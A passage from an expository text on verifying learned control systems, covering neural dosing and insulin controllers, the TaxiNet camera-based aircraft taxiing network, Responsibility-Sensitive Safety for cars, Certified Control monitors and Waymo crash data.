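| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 15 s | 61 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No result | No result |

\* The requirement is false, so the time is for computing the reachable states.

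How hard a system is to verify depends on how the plant moves as well as how many variables it has. Cruise control, with six variables, took half a second, while no tool succeeded on docking, which has four. CLIPPER encloses the reachable states in a box at each step. When the true set rotates, as it does for a vehicle that changes heading, the box has to grow to contain it, and the unreachable states this adds accumulate over time.

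Whether verification succeeds can also depend on the choice of controller. Kresse and colleagues verified three controllers for a version of the docking task, after repairs, but these were their own grid controllers. Repairing the worst one meant changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) went further by training the controller with the proof in mind from the start. Their certificate shows contraction, meaning that any two runs of the system move closer together at a guaranteed rate, so a drone that starts off course converges on its planned path. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, they trained a controller and a certificate, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, in 644 seconds. Checking the certificate involves a ten-by-ten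 matrix whose entries each lie in a range. Trying every combination of the entries' extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but a theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

That result is impressive, but the guarantee applies only while the drone stays inside the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that it does, which is a serious gap. In some simulated runs the drone left the region, although the controller brought it back. The proof also places no limit on the control inputs, but real motors have limits.

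### When the patient differs from the equations

In the pump example, suppose the patient's kidneys fail and the body removes only 2% of the drug per hour instead of 10%. The concentration then settles at 6/0.22, or about 27 mg per litre. This is below the limit of 30, so the barrier proof still holds, but the daily exposure is 655, above the target range. The Lyapunov function no longer proves that the concentration settles at the target of 20.

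A sensor error makes things worse. If the sensor reads e too low, then at a true concentration of 30 the pump still adds 0.2e per hour, while the body removes 30k, where k is the fraction removed per hour. The limit holds only if

e ≤ 150k.

The sensor may read up to 15 too low with healthy kidneys but only 3 too low with k = 0.02, so an engineer has to bound both errors together.

For the 12-hourly doses, the volume V matters more. If the true volume is 40 litres instead of 50, a first dose of 3,000 mg takes the concentration to 37.5 instead of 30. A verifier could check the condition for the smallest plausible V, but patients with larger volumes would then get smaller doses. This is harder for the patients who most need the drug. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* notes that sepsis, organ dysfunction and dialysis can rapidly change how a critically ill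 patient's body handles it.

Certificates can allow for disturbances if their size is bounded. Li and colleagues give a version in which V falls by a fraction κ at each step but a disturbance adds at most ν. If V starts below a level that is at least ν/κ, it stays below that level. For example, if V falls by 10% per step and the disturbance adds at most 0.2, a system that starts with V below 2 keeps V below 2.

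The bound has to come from the plant. A group at MIT included sensor models when it trained and verified a controller for a simulated drone that hovers using lidar, but Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* lists wind gusts and camera images as future work.

### Dosing rules and learned dosers in clinical use

Hospitals dose vancomycin with engineered methods. A population model gives typical values of the constants in the dosing equations for patients of a given age, weight and kidney function, and Bayesian forecasting adjusts them once blood test results arrive. A clinician decides the dose. The equations resemble those in *Vancomycert*, but unlike the verified network, this method re-estimates the constants for each patient during treatment.

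Machine learning has so far mostly improved the predictions. *Development and evaluation of machine learning-based prediction-modelling for initial vancomycin serum concentrations* found that, before any blood test, it can predict the first concentration in intensive-care patients with sepsis more accurately than population models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning and population pharmacokinetics*, compared such predictions on hospital records. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* describes virtual trials in which learned dosing brought more children into the target range. None of this work used a learned controller to set a patient's vancomycin dose.

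Insulin dosing is further along, because a wearable sensor measures glucose every few minutes and a pump can act on the readings. The engineered standard is model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the patient's glucose and picks the best doses. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a trial with 36 adults in which such a controller raised the share of time patients spent in the healthy glucose range from 61% to 69% and cut the share below that range from 3.5% to 1.6%.

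Learned dosing controllers have been tested on people. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a study by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults with type 1 diabetes spent a week using AIDANET, an 11-kilobyte neural network that imitates a model predictive controller. Average glucose was slightly lower than in a week with the patients' usual commercial systems, and time below the healthy range was 1.6%. On recorded data, 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original controller's, and the two never differed when glucose was low. A one-week study of six people can reveal little about rare failures, and tests on recorded data do not bound the largest possible difference between the two controllers. A verifier might be able to bound that difference because the network is so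 small.

Meals are harder to handle because the equations for glucose and insulin cannot determine whether the patient has eaten, though they can predict the effect of a wrongly timed dose. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a system in which a neural network detects meals from the data and delivers insulin for them. The system detected 83% of meals, after 26 minutes on average, and about one detection in six was false.

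## Aircraft taxiing by camera: why a perception network has no complete specification

An insulin pump's meal detector works from one glucose reading every few minutes. An aircraft that steers by camera needs only two numbers, its distance from the centreline and the direction it is pointing, but it must get them from hundreds of thousands of pixel values per image.

TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, estimates both. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and TaxiNet turns each image into an offset p, in metres, and a heading error θ, in degrees. A short engineered rule then steers. For a smaller network that does the same job, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule as

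φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle in degrees. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it. The equations of motion are just as short:

p' = p + vΔt sin θ,

θ' = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

Here v is the taxiing speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt is the time step. All the difficulty comes from the camera and the network. With exact values of p and θ, this would be one of the easier closed-loop problems in the field, since it has two state variables and a one-line controller.

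### What would count as a correct answer?

The offset is a well-defined physical distance that a surveyor could measure with a tape. So a specification for the network might read: "if an image shows the runway from offset p and heading θ, the estimates are within 1 metre of p and 5 degrees of θ." Checking the estimates against p and θ is simple arithmetic, but nobody has a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixel values show a runway from a given position.

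For the collision-avoidance networks, "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" was a range on one input. TaxiNet's images have 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, and "the centreline is 2 metres to the left" can't be written as a range on any of them. Each number also depends on the sun, the clouds, the wetness of the tarmac and the camera. Katz and colleagues point out that a specification would have to define, in pixel space, all the images that look like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) makes the more general point that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of images a system might receive.

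A program that decides whether an image shows a runway from a given offset can't serve as the network's specification, because it would itself be a perception system and need its own specification. Labelled photographs don't specify the task completely either, since they give the right answer for only a finite set of images.

Even a small perception network can lack a complete specification. The one that Katz and colleagues studied takes grey images of only 8 × 16 pixels, so it has 128 inputs. With 256 levels of grey, there are about 10³⁰⁸ such images, and nobody can say which of them are runways, so even an infinitely fast verifier would have no complete specification to check the network against. A larger network adds a second difficulty, because even a well-defined question about it may take too long to settle. Verifiers have become much better at settling such questions, as the image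 classifier with 138 million weights in the 2026 competition showed, but this doesn't help define which images are runways.

### Local robustness as a substitute

Most verification of image networks therefore asks a different question. A classifier N is locally robust at an image x if

N(x') = N(x) for every x' in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε.

If a network outputs numbers, the requirement is that those numbers change by no more than some tolerance. This is a proper specification that any verifier can take as input. It needs no definition of a runway, because it only compares the network's outputs with each other.

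*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a network that Airbus was developing to recognise objects from a taxiing aircraft. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and sorts 32 × 32 grey images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the verification covered only those. The table gives results for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in time. Pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

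| Permitted change | Proved robust | Refuted | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pixels shift together by up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| All pixels shift together by up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Each pixel changes independently by up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Each pixel changes independently by up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

A brightness shift has one free number, while independent noise has 1,024, so noise gives an adversary far more options and makes verification much harder. Elboher and colleagues find the brightness results somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is unpredictable and camera noise can partly be filtered out. That seems fair, but real light rarely changes every pixel by the same amount. Glare washes out one part of the image and a shadow darkens another.

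A more basic limitation is that a robustness check doesn't test whether the network's answer is correct. The network got the other 197 test images wrong, but it could still be perfectly robust around each of them. A network that gave the same answer to every input would pass, as it would pass diffRL's checks.

Engineers also can't complete the specification by requiring robustness at every possible image. Any image can be turned into any other in at most 20 steps that each change no pixel by more than 0.05, so a classifier that was robust everywhere would have to give every image the same answer. The requirement makes sense only for images whose correct answer is clear, and to list those, someone would again have to say which pixel arrays show what. Researchers instead check robustness around the photographs they have. Fog, or an airport that isn't in the collection, changes most pixels by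 far more than 0.05, so the proofs don't cover those images.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues tried to supply the missing set of images by training a second neural network to generate them. They trained this generator, G, on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. G turns an offset, a heading and two extra numbers z into an image. The extra numbers represent other variation in the images, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They trained G against another network, which learned to distinguish G's images from the simulator's.

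Feeding the generator's output into the perception network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128. Verification then works as it did for HorizontalCAS, with offset and heading divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over all offsets and headings in the cell and all permitted values of z.

For an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway and points within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centreline after 16 seconds of taxiing and stays there. This closed-loop guarantee has no time limit and applies to a controller that steers from images.

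The guarantee holds only for images that G can produce, which almost certainly don't include the exact images the camera will see. With four inputs, the generator's images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a little noise in one pixel is enough to take a real image off it. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest image that G can produce. This test helps compare generators, and it exposed one that could produce only the gaps between the centreline dashes. But it used the generator's training images, so it provides no information about other weather or another runway. Katz and colleagues leave combining the generator with pixel noise and covering other weather conditions to future work.

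After a first round of verification, the researchers noticed that the generator produced images with odd artefacts when z was near the ends of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was sensible, since no camera would have produced those images. But they had to decide by eye which images counted as real, so the theorem still depends on their judgement.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) improves the test. It uses images held out from training and compares the position that the perception network estimates from generated images with its estimate from real ones. This comparison is more relevant because a generated image may differ from the real one in many pixels and still lead to the same steering. However, the comparison plots only the median and the middle half of the estimates, and a safety proof depends on the extremes.

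### Measured error rates in place of images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled the system without images, replacing both the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often TaxiNet gets each situation wrong. They divided offsets into five classes and headings into three, and counted TaxiNet's outputs on 11,108 images from Boeing. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as the first turned class and 148 as the second, so for a straight heading the model uses probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

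At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the table, applies the steering rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the exact probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, and a query covering 30 steps takes less than a tenth of a second.

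Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard. They extracted conditions on the values of TaxiNet's internal units that tend to accompany large errors. Whenever one of those conditions held, the system took another image, and it stopped after too many failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed. Among those, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the computed risk of leaving the taxiway fell.

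All this assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change, as Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by splitting the images into bright and dark. TaxiNet's accuracy on heading was 91% for the bright images and 54% for the dark ones. They then computed the maximum probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft at least 90% likely to start on the centreline and pointing straight.

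| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of an error |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure greatly overstates the risk on a sunny day and greatly understates it on a dark one. Watson and colleagues instead use a separate table for each condition, with a rule for combining them in any order. If each stretch has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a state from which the same bound holds for the next stretch, then the error probability over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 3% and ten stretches, this bound is about 26%.

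An expert still has to list the conditions, and each condition on the list can have the same problem. For example, "bright" may group together images with and without the aircraft's own shadow.

Drawing TaxiNet's reading at random, independently at each step, is also questionable because it may understate the chance of a long run of the same error, which is what takes an aircraft off a taxiway. In the pooled table, TaxiNet misreads a straight heading 32.5% of the time, so five misreadings in a row would have a probability of about 0.4% if they were independent. But if a shadow causes the first misreading, it will probably still be there in the next four images, and the true probability could be much closer to 32.5%.

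The model can also omit rare errors. In 2,101 images, TaxiNet never made one of the two possible confusions between the turned headings, so the model gives that error a probability of zero, though a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would fit the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but the intervals also left out errors that never occurred in the sample, and the calculation was too slow beyond four steps.

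### Geometry of the scene and joint limits on keypoints

A runway is flat and its markings are standardised, so geometry determines much of what a camera should see from a given position. A homography is the formula that maps one view of a flat surface to another. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses it to check networks against three-dimensional camera movements, and found previously unreported weaknesses in standard benchmark networks. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) also uses geometric models to estimate position and orientation.

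These sets of images have a clear meaning, which is an advantage over a ball of pixel noise. Using them means assuming that the view changes only as the formula describes. Katz and colleagues had decided against geometric methods because an exact mapping from position to image often doesn't exist for complicated real scenes.

Geometry can also help with the other half of the specification, the acceptable error in the network's output. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, studied a network that finds 23 keypoints, such as points on the wings and tail, in an image of a parked aircraft. A standard optimisation program then computes the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. Luo and Liu used a linear approximation to convert the permitted error in position and orientation into a joint limit on all the keypoint errors.

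A joint limit on keypoint errors is less strict than a separate limit for each keypoint. Suppose two keypoints have errors of e₁ and e₂ pixels. Their sum affects the estimated position and must satisfy |e₁ + e₂| ≤ 4, while their difference affects the estimated angle and must satisfy |e₁ − e₂| ≤ 8. Errors of 5 and −3 meet both requirements. If the verifier has to check each keypoint separately, the largest limit it can apply to both and still guarantee the requirements is 2 pixels, which would reject this harmless case.

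Luo and Liu allowed errors of up to 5 degrees in rotation, 2 metres in two directions and 10 metres in the third, and pasted one small object, such as a person or a vehicle, into the background. Their method verified 196 of 198 images, while the earlier method, which checked each keypoint separately, verified none. With limits five times stricter, the network's answers were acceptable on only 97 of the 200 unaltered images, and the other 103 were left out. The method verified 10 of those 97, although 86 passed random testing.

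The weak point of this verification is its set of inputs. Luo and Liu verify every blend of the original image with up to four altered copies. If one copy has a person beside the wing, the blends include that person at every degree of transparency, which no camera would record. They don't include the same person standing a metre further left. For brightness, Luo and Liu considered changes of at most 2 levels out of 255. They compared their results with 100 random samples from each set of blends, which tests how precise the verifier is but not whether the blends resemble real airport images.

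### Proofs that assume a bound on the error

The tank's proof needed only a limit on the gauge error, and the same idea works here. Suppose the estimates are p + a and θ + b, where a and b are constant errors. The aircraft settles where the steering angle and the true heading error are both zero, which happens at

p = −(a + 0.59b).

A constant heading error of 5 degrees moves the aircraft about 3 metres off the centreline. On a runway that extends 10 metres to either side, a constant error of 17 degrees would take it over the edge.

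In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analyze errors that change from moment to moment in the most harmful way. For each starting state, they compute the aircraft's smallest distance from the runway's edge if an adversary chose a and b within fixed limits throughout. The aircraft is safe if this distance is positive. Because the steering rule is simple, the worst errors have an exact formula, and each calculation takes at most two seconds on a graphics card.

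The limits come from the errors on a set of simulated test images. An aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limits cover 99.68% of those errors. If they cover 99.7%, the original steering rule fails, but other choices of its two coefficients still pass. Too much weight on the offset makes the aircraft overcorrect when its position estimate is wrong, and too much weight on heading lets it drift sideways while it appears to be aligned.

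This is probably the cleanest of the four approaches, because it reduces everything uncertain about perception to two limits on the network's error. Those limits are measured, however, and proving them would require showing that the error stays within them for every image of the runway, which is the specification that nobody could write. Lin and colleagues correctly argue that the limits can always be made wide enough to contain every error that occurs in operation, but no one knows in advance how wide that is, and the proof already fails for limits slightly wider than the ones they verified.

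Even on images like those in the test set, about 3 errors in 1,000 fall outside the limits. At one image per second, a 20-second run would have roughly a 6% chance of containing at least one such error, if errors were independent. A single bad estimate would do little harm at taxiing speed, but several in a row could, and the proof does not cover that case.

### Specifying only the whole system

A good reply to the lack of a complete specification for the perception network is to specify only what the whole system must do, as Seshia and colleagues also suggested for road vehicles. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that checks such specifications in simulation.

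In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the toolkit on TaxiNet. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the aircraft started the tests up to 8 metres away, Fremont and colleagues gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. They varied the starting position and heading, time of day, cloud type and amount of rain, and used a flight simulator to generate the camera images.

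TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in the early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they gave the steering rule the true position instead of TaxiNet's estimate, every run that had failed now passed, so TaxiNet's estimates had caused all the failures.

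These findings are more useful to an engineer than a list of pixel perturbations, and led directly to better training data. Retraining on a wider range of conditions raised the pass rate to 82%. A version trained with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway reached 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, but this version did worse than the other retrained ones on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, adding images of the crossing to an already retrained network lowered its pass rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for deployment.

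The reply is right about where the requirement belongs, and any serious project should adopt it, but it doesn't provide a proof. Even if all 4,000 runs had succeeded, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 run in 1,300 fails, and only for the simulator's mix of weather and starting positions.

"Within 1.5 metres of the centreline" is a complete and precise Φ, but proving it still requires the missing definition, now in the environment model E. The proof has to cover every case that E allows, so E must define which images the camera may deliver at each position. The generator, the error table, the geometric formula and the error bound are four substitutes for this definition, and each relies on data from a simulator or a limited set of photographs.

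Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) reach a similar diagnosis in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They work from theorem proving, where safety proofs assume the positions of all relevant objects are known. Their system finds those objects in video-game images by template matching and blocks unsafe actions, but they note that nothing guarantees the matching is correct. They suggest writing partial specifications that follow from the task, especially ones about time, such as that objects don't vanish and that their motion is physically plausible.

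For taxiing, it is easy to write a requirement that successive position estimates be consistent with the aircraft's motion. At 5 metres per second and a heading error of at most 30 degrees, the aircraft's offset from the centreline can't change by more than 2.5 metres in a second. If two estimates one second apart differ by 6 metres, at least one of them is wrong by 1.75 metres or more, and a run-time monitor can detect this without any definition of a runway. A network that mistakes the edge line for the centreline in every image would pass the check, because its error hardly changes. Detecting that mistake requires a second source of position with its own error bound, such as satellite navigation.

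## Road driving: a written safety rule that depends on perception

Like a taxiing aircraft, a car has to estimate its own position, but it also has to estimate the positions and speeds of everyone around it, some of whom may do something foolish. "Never be in a collision" is not a usable specification, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape another car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua therefore proposed a weaker requirement in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), that the car never cause a collision. They wrote it for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

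RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. It restricts only the car's actions, not how it chooses them, so it can apply to an engineered or a learned controller.

### The safe following distance

In the first rule, a car travelling at speed *v* follows another travelling at speed *w*. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at *c*, the hardest braking RSS allows for. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to react, and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder.

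The front car stops after w²/(2c). The rear car covers vρ + aρ²/2 while reacting, reaches a speed of v + aρ, and needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The gap has to make up the difference:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c), or zero if that is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. Since b is smaller than c, once the front car is slower than the rear car it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both stop.

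For example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, and a = 3, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 15 + 0.4 + 124 = 139.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 56.3, so d is about 83 metres.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must keep its acceleration within a for ρ seconds, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than c. When several cars are nearby, the controller calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of their possible actions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the car-following rule safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and carried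 the proof over to executable code.

### Too cautious, or incomplete

The proof works for many choices of the four numbers, but the choice decides whether the car can drive normally.

| Assumption | Required gap at 30 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 83 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 21 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 139 m |

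Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres at this speed. If a car kept an 83-metre gap, other drivers would repeatedly move into it, and the car would have to slow down each time. The 21-metre gap is practical, but it relies on braking that a wet road may not allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, since choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of each other.

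RSS also leaves out some dangers on purpose. A car passing a parked van may assume that no hidden pedestrian will run out, because otherwise it would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. If a child does run out too late for the car to avoid a collision, the car will hit the child despite complying with RSS. None of the five rules is a speed limit. If all road users complied with RSS, there would be no collisions. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the approach to automatic braking for human drivers. But some road users will always break the rules, so a proof that the car is never to blame doesn't show how many people it will injure.

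### When perception is wrong

The formula depends on the car having detected the one in front and measured its distance and speed correctly. Suppose the car keeps a gap that it measures as exactly 83 metres, and the worst case then happens.

- If the distance reading is 10% too high, the true gap is about 76 metres. The rear car hits the front one at 28 km/h.
- If the front car is really travelling at 25 metres per second instead of 30, the safe gap is 100 metres. The impact is at 42 km/h.
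- If the car has missed the front car altogether, the rule requires no gap, and the impact could be at full speed.
- If the car sees a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead that isn't there, the rule orders it to brake, and someone may hit it from behind.

An engineer can allow for the first two errors by adding a margin to the formula, as with the tank's gauge. For the 10% error, a measured gap of about 91 metres is enough. A margin doesn't help when the system fails to detect a car.

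Even a small measurement error can matter if it puts a vehicle in the wrong lane. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a vehicle is stopped 150 metres ahead, and an error of 5 metres, about 3.3% of the distance, can determine whether it seems to be in the lane or beside the road. A car approaching at 30 metres per second has to start braking at once if the vehicle is in its lane, but can drive on if the vehicle is beside the road. A useful limit on perception errors therefore has to refer to lanes as well as distances.

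Mobileye uses redundancy to address outright misses. Three subsystems based on different technologies each classify the situation as dangerous or safe, and the majority decides. Each can make two kinds of dangerous mistake, missing a danger or imagining one. Suppose that, for each kind, a subsystem makes the mistake with probability at most p per hour, and any two make it together with probability at most kp², where k = 1 would mean that their errors are independent. With three pairs and two kinds of mistake, the combined system errs with probability at most 6kp² per hour. If p = 10⁻⁵ and k = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets Mobileye's target of one error in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem on roughly 10⁵ hours of recorded driving instead of testing the whole system on 10⁹ hours.

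The weak point is k, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue should be small for physical reasons. In fog, for example, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, tends to report objects that aren't there. Their argument is plausible, but k = 100 would already put the error rate at 60 times the target. To rule out k = 100 by measurement, testers would have to show that two subsystems fail together less than once in 10⁸ hours, which takes about a thousand times as much driving as the 10⁵ hours needed to test each one separately.

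### Certified Control: evidence for every action

A monitor with a fallback, as in data-centre cooling, doesn't solve this problem if it gets its distances from the same perception system. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that giving the monitor a second, simpler perception system would not work either, because it could not meet all three requirements for a monitor: being simple enough to verify, not stopping the car needlessly, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions.

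A lidar monitor could ignore snow by braking only when more than 10% of points come from nearby, but it would also ignore a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, the car would brake for snowflakes. Telling a motorcycle from snow requires a filtering algorithm, or usually a neural network if the sensor is a camera, either of which makes the monitor too complicated to verify.

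Their alternative uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main system does all the perception and sends the monitor a certificate, which here means a package of evidence for one action at one moment. It contains the proposed action, selected sensor readings, and sometimes an interpretation of them, such as where the lane lines are. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can select readings but can't forge them. If the evidence is inadequate, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

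To keep driving, the main system has to show that the lane is clear for the whole stopping distance. Each lidar point is evidence that nothing stood between the sensor and that point. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section, and that neighbouring points are no more than a set spacing apart. Any closer obstacle wider and taller than that spacing would have blocked at least one line of sight. The main system can leave out points that came from snowflakes, because enough others remain. If it leaves out the points from a real obstacle, the check fails because the remaining points are too far apart.

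Jackson and colleagues built this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificates when the way was clear. When they altered the main system to filter out thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificates. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the lidar part of the main system, including its libraries. They proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and an SMT solver confirmed the geometric argument for rows of up to 99 points. This lidar prototype did not include the signatures.

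A second monitor checked lane lines. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, it caught several mistakes, but it also rejected a lane because the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a real car. A third monitor combined a camera with lidar. It rejected a strip of tape that was on a raised platform but looked to the camera just like a lane line on the ground. Jackson and colleagues designed that test after a Tesla had nearly driven into a concrete barrier, apparently because it mistook a reflection for a lane line.

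The lidar check avoids TaxiNet's problem because its specification concerns only solid objects above a certain size, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. However, the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a pole thinner than the spacing. It is also much stricter than RSS. With the numbers above, the stopping distance is 139 metres, so the monitor would stop a car that was following another at 83 metres, which is safe under RSS. To permit the shorter gap, the certificate would also have to contain evidence of the front car's speed. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS conditions to certificates but did not build that version.

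### Separate modules or one network

Both methods suit a system with separate parts. In the system Mobileye describes, sensing lists the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians with their positions and speeds. Planning then picks one of about 10,000 manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car, and a third part carries it out. Learning can help with sensing and with ranking the manoeuvres, while RSS limits which ones the car may choose.

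Tesla has moved to the opposite design, known as end-to-end. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes the release notes for version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which say that a single neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In a demonstration covered by InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the software has no line of code for identifying a roundabout. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla made the software fully end-to-end at the end of September 2024.

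A network trained on whole drives can learn responses that nobody thought to write down, which is useful because a list of objects and rules always leaves something out. However, such a network doesn't have to compute the distance to the car ahead, so there may be no number to put into the RSS formula. Tesla could run a separate perception system alongside it for checking, but that system would have all the problems described above. Jackson and colleagues say their method doesn't fit end-to-end learning, because end-to-end learning offers no chain of reasoning to turn into a certificate.

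Learning from human drivers can also conflict with rules that are easy to write. In Musk's demonstration, the car slowed down at a stop sign but didn't stop completely. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of people do. The rule "speed zero at the line" can be checked with one comparison, but a network that imitates ordinary drivers will learn to break it unless engineers select its examples carefully.

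### The crash record

The best road data come from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways.

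These are the company's own calculations, but they use public crash reports, and an independent study supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the study, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each crash report to judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

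The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

The types of crash that remain fit the reasoning behind RSS. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS results, found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, then, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo, which no rule about the Waymo's own following distance can prevent.

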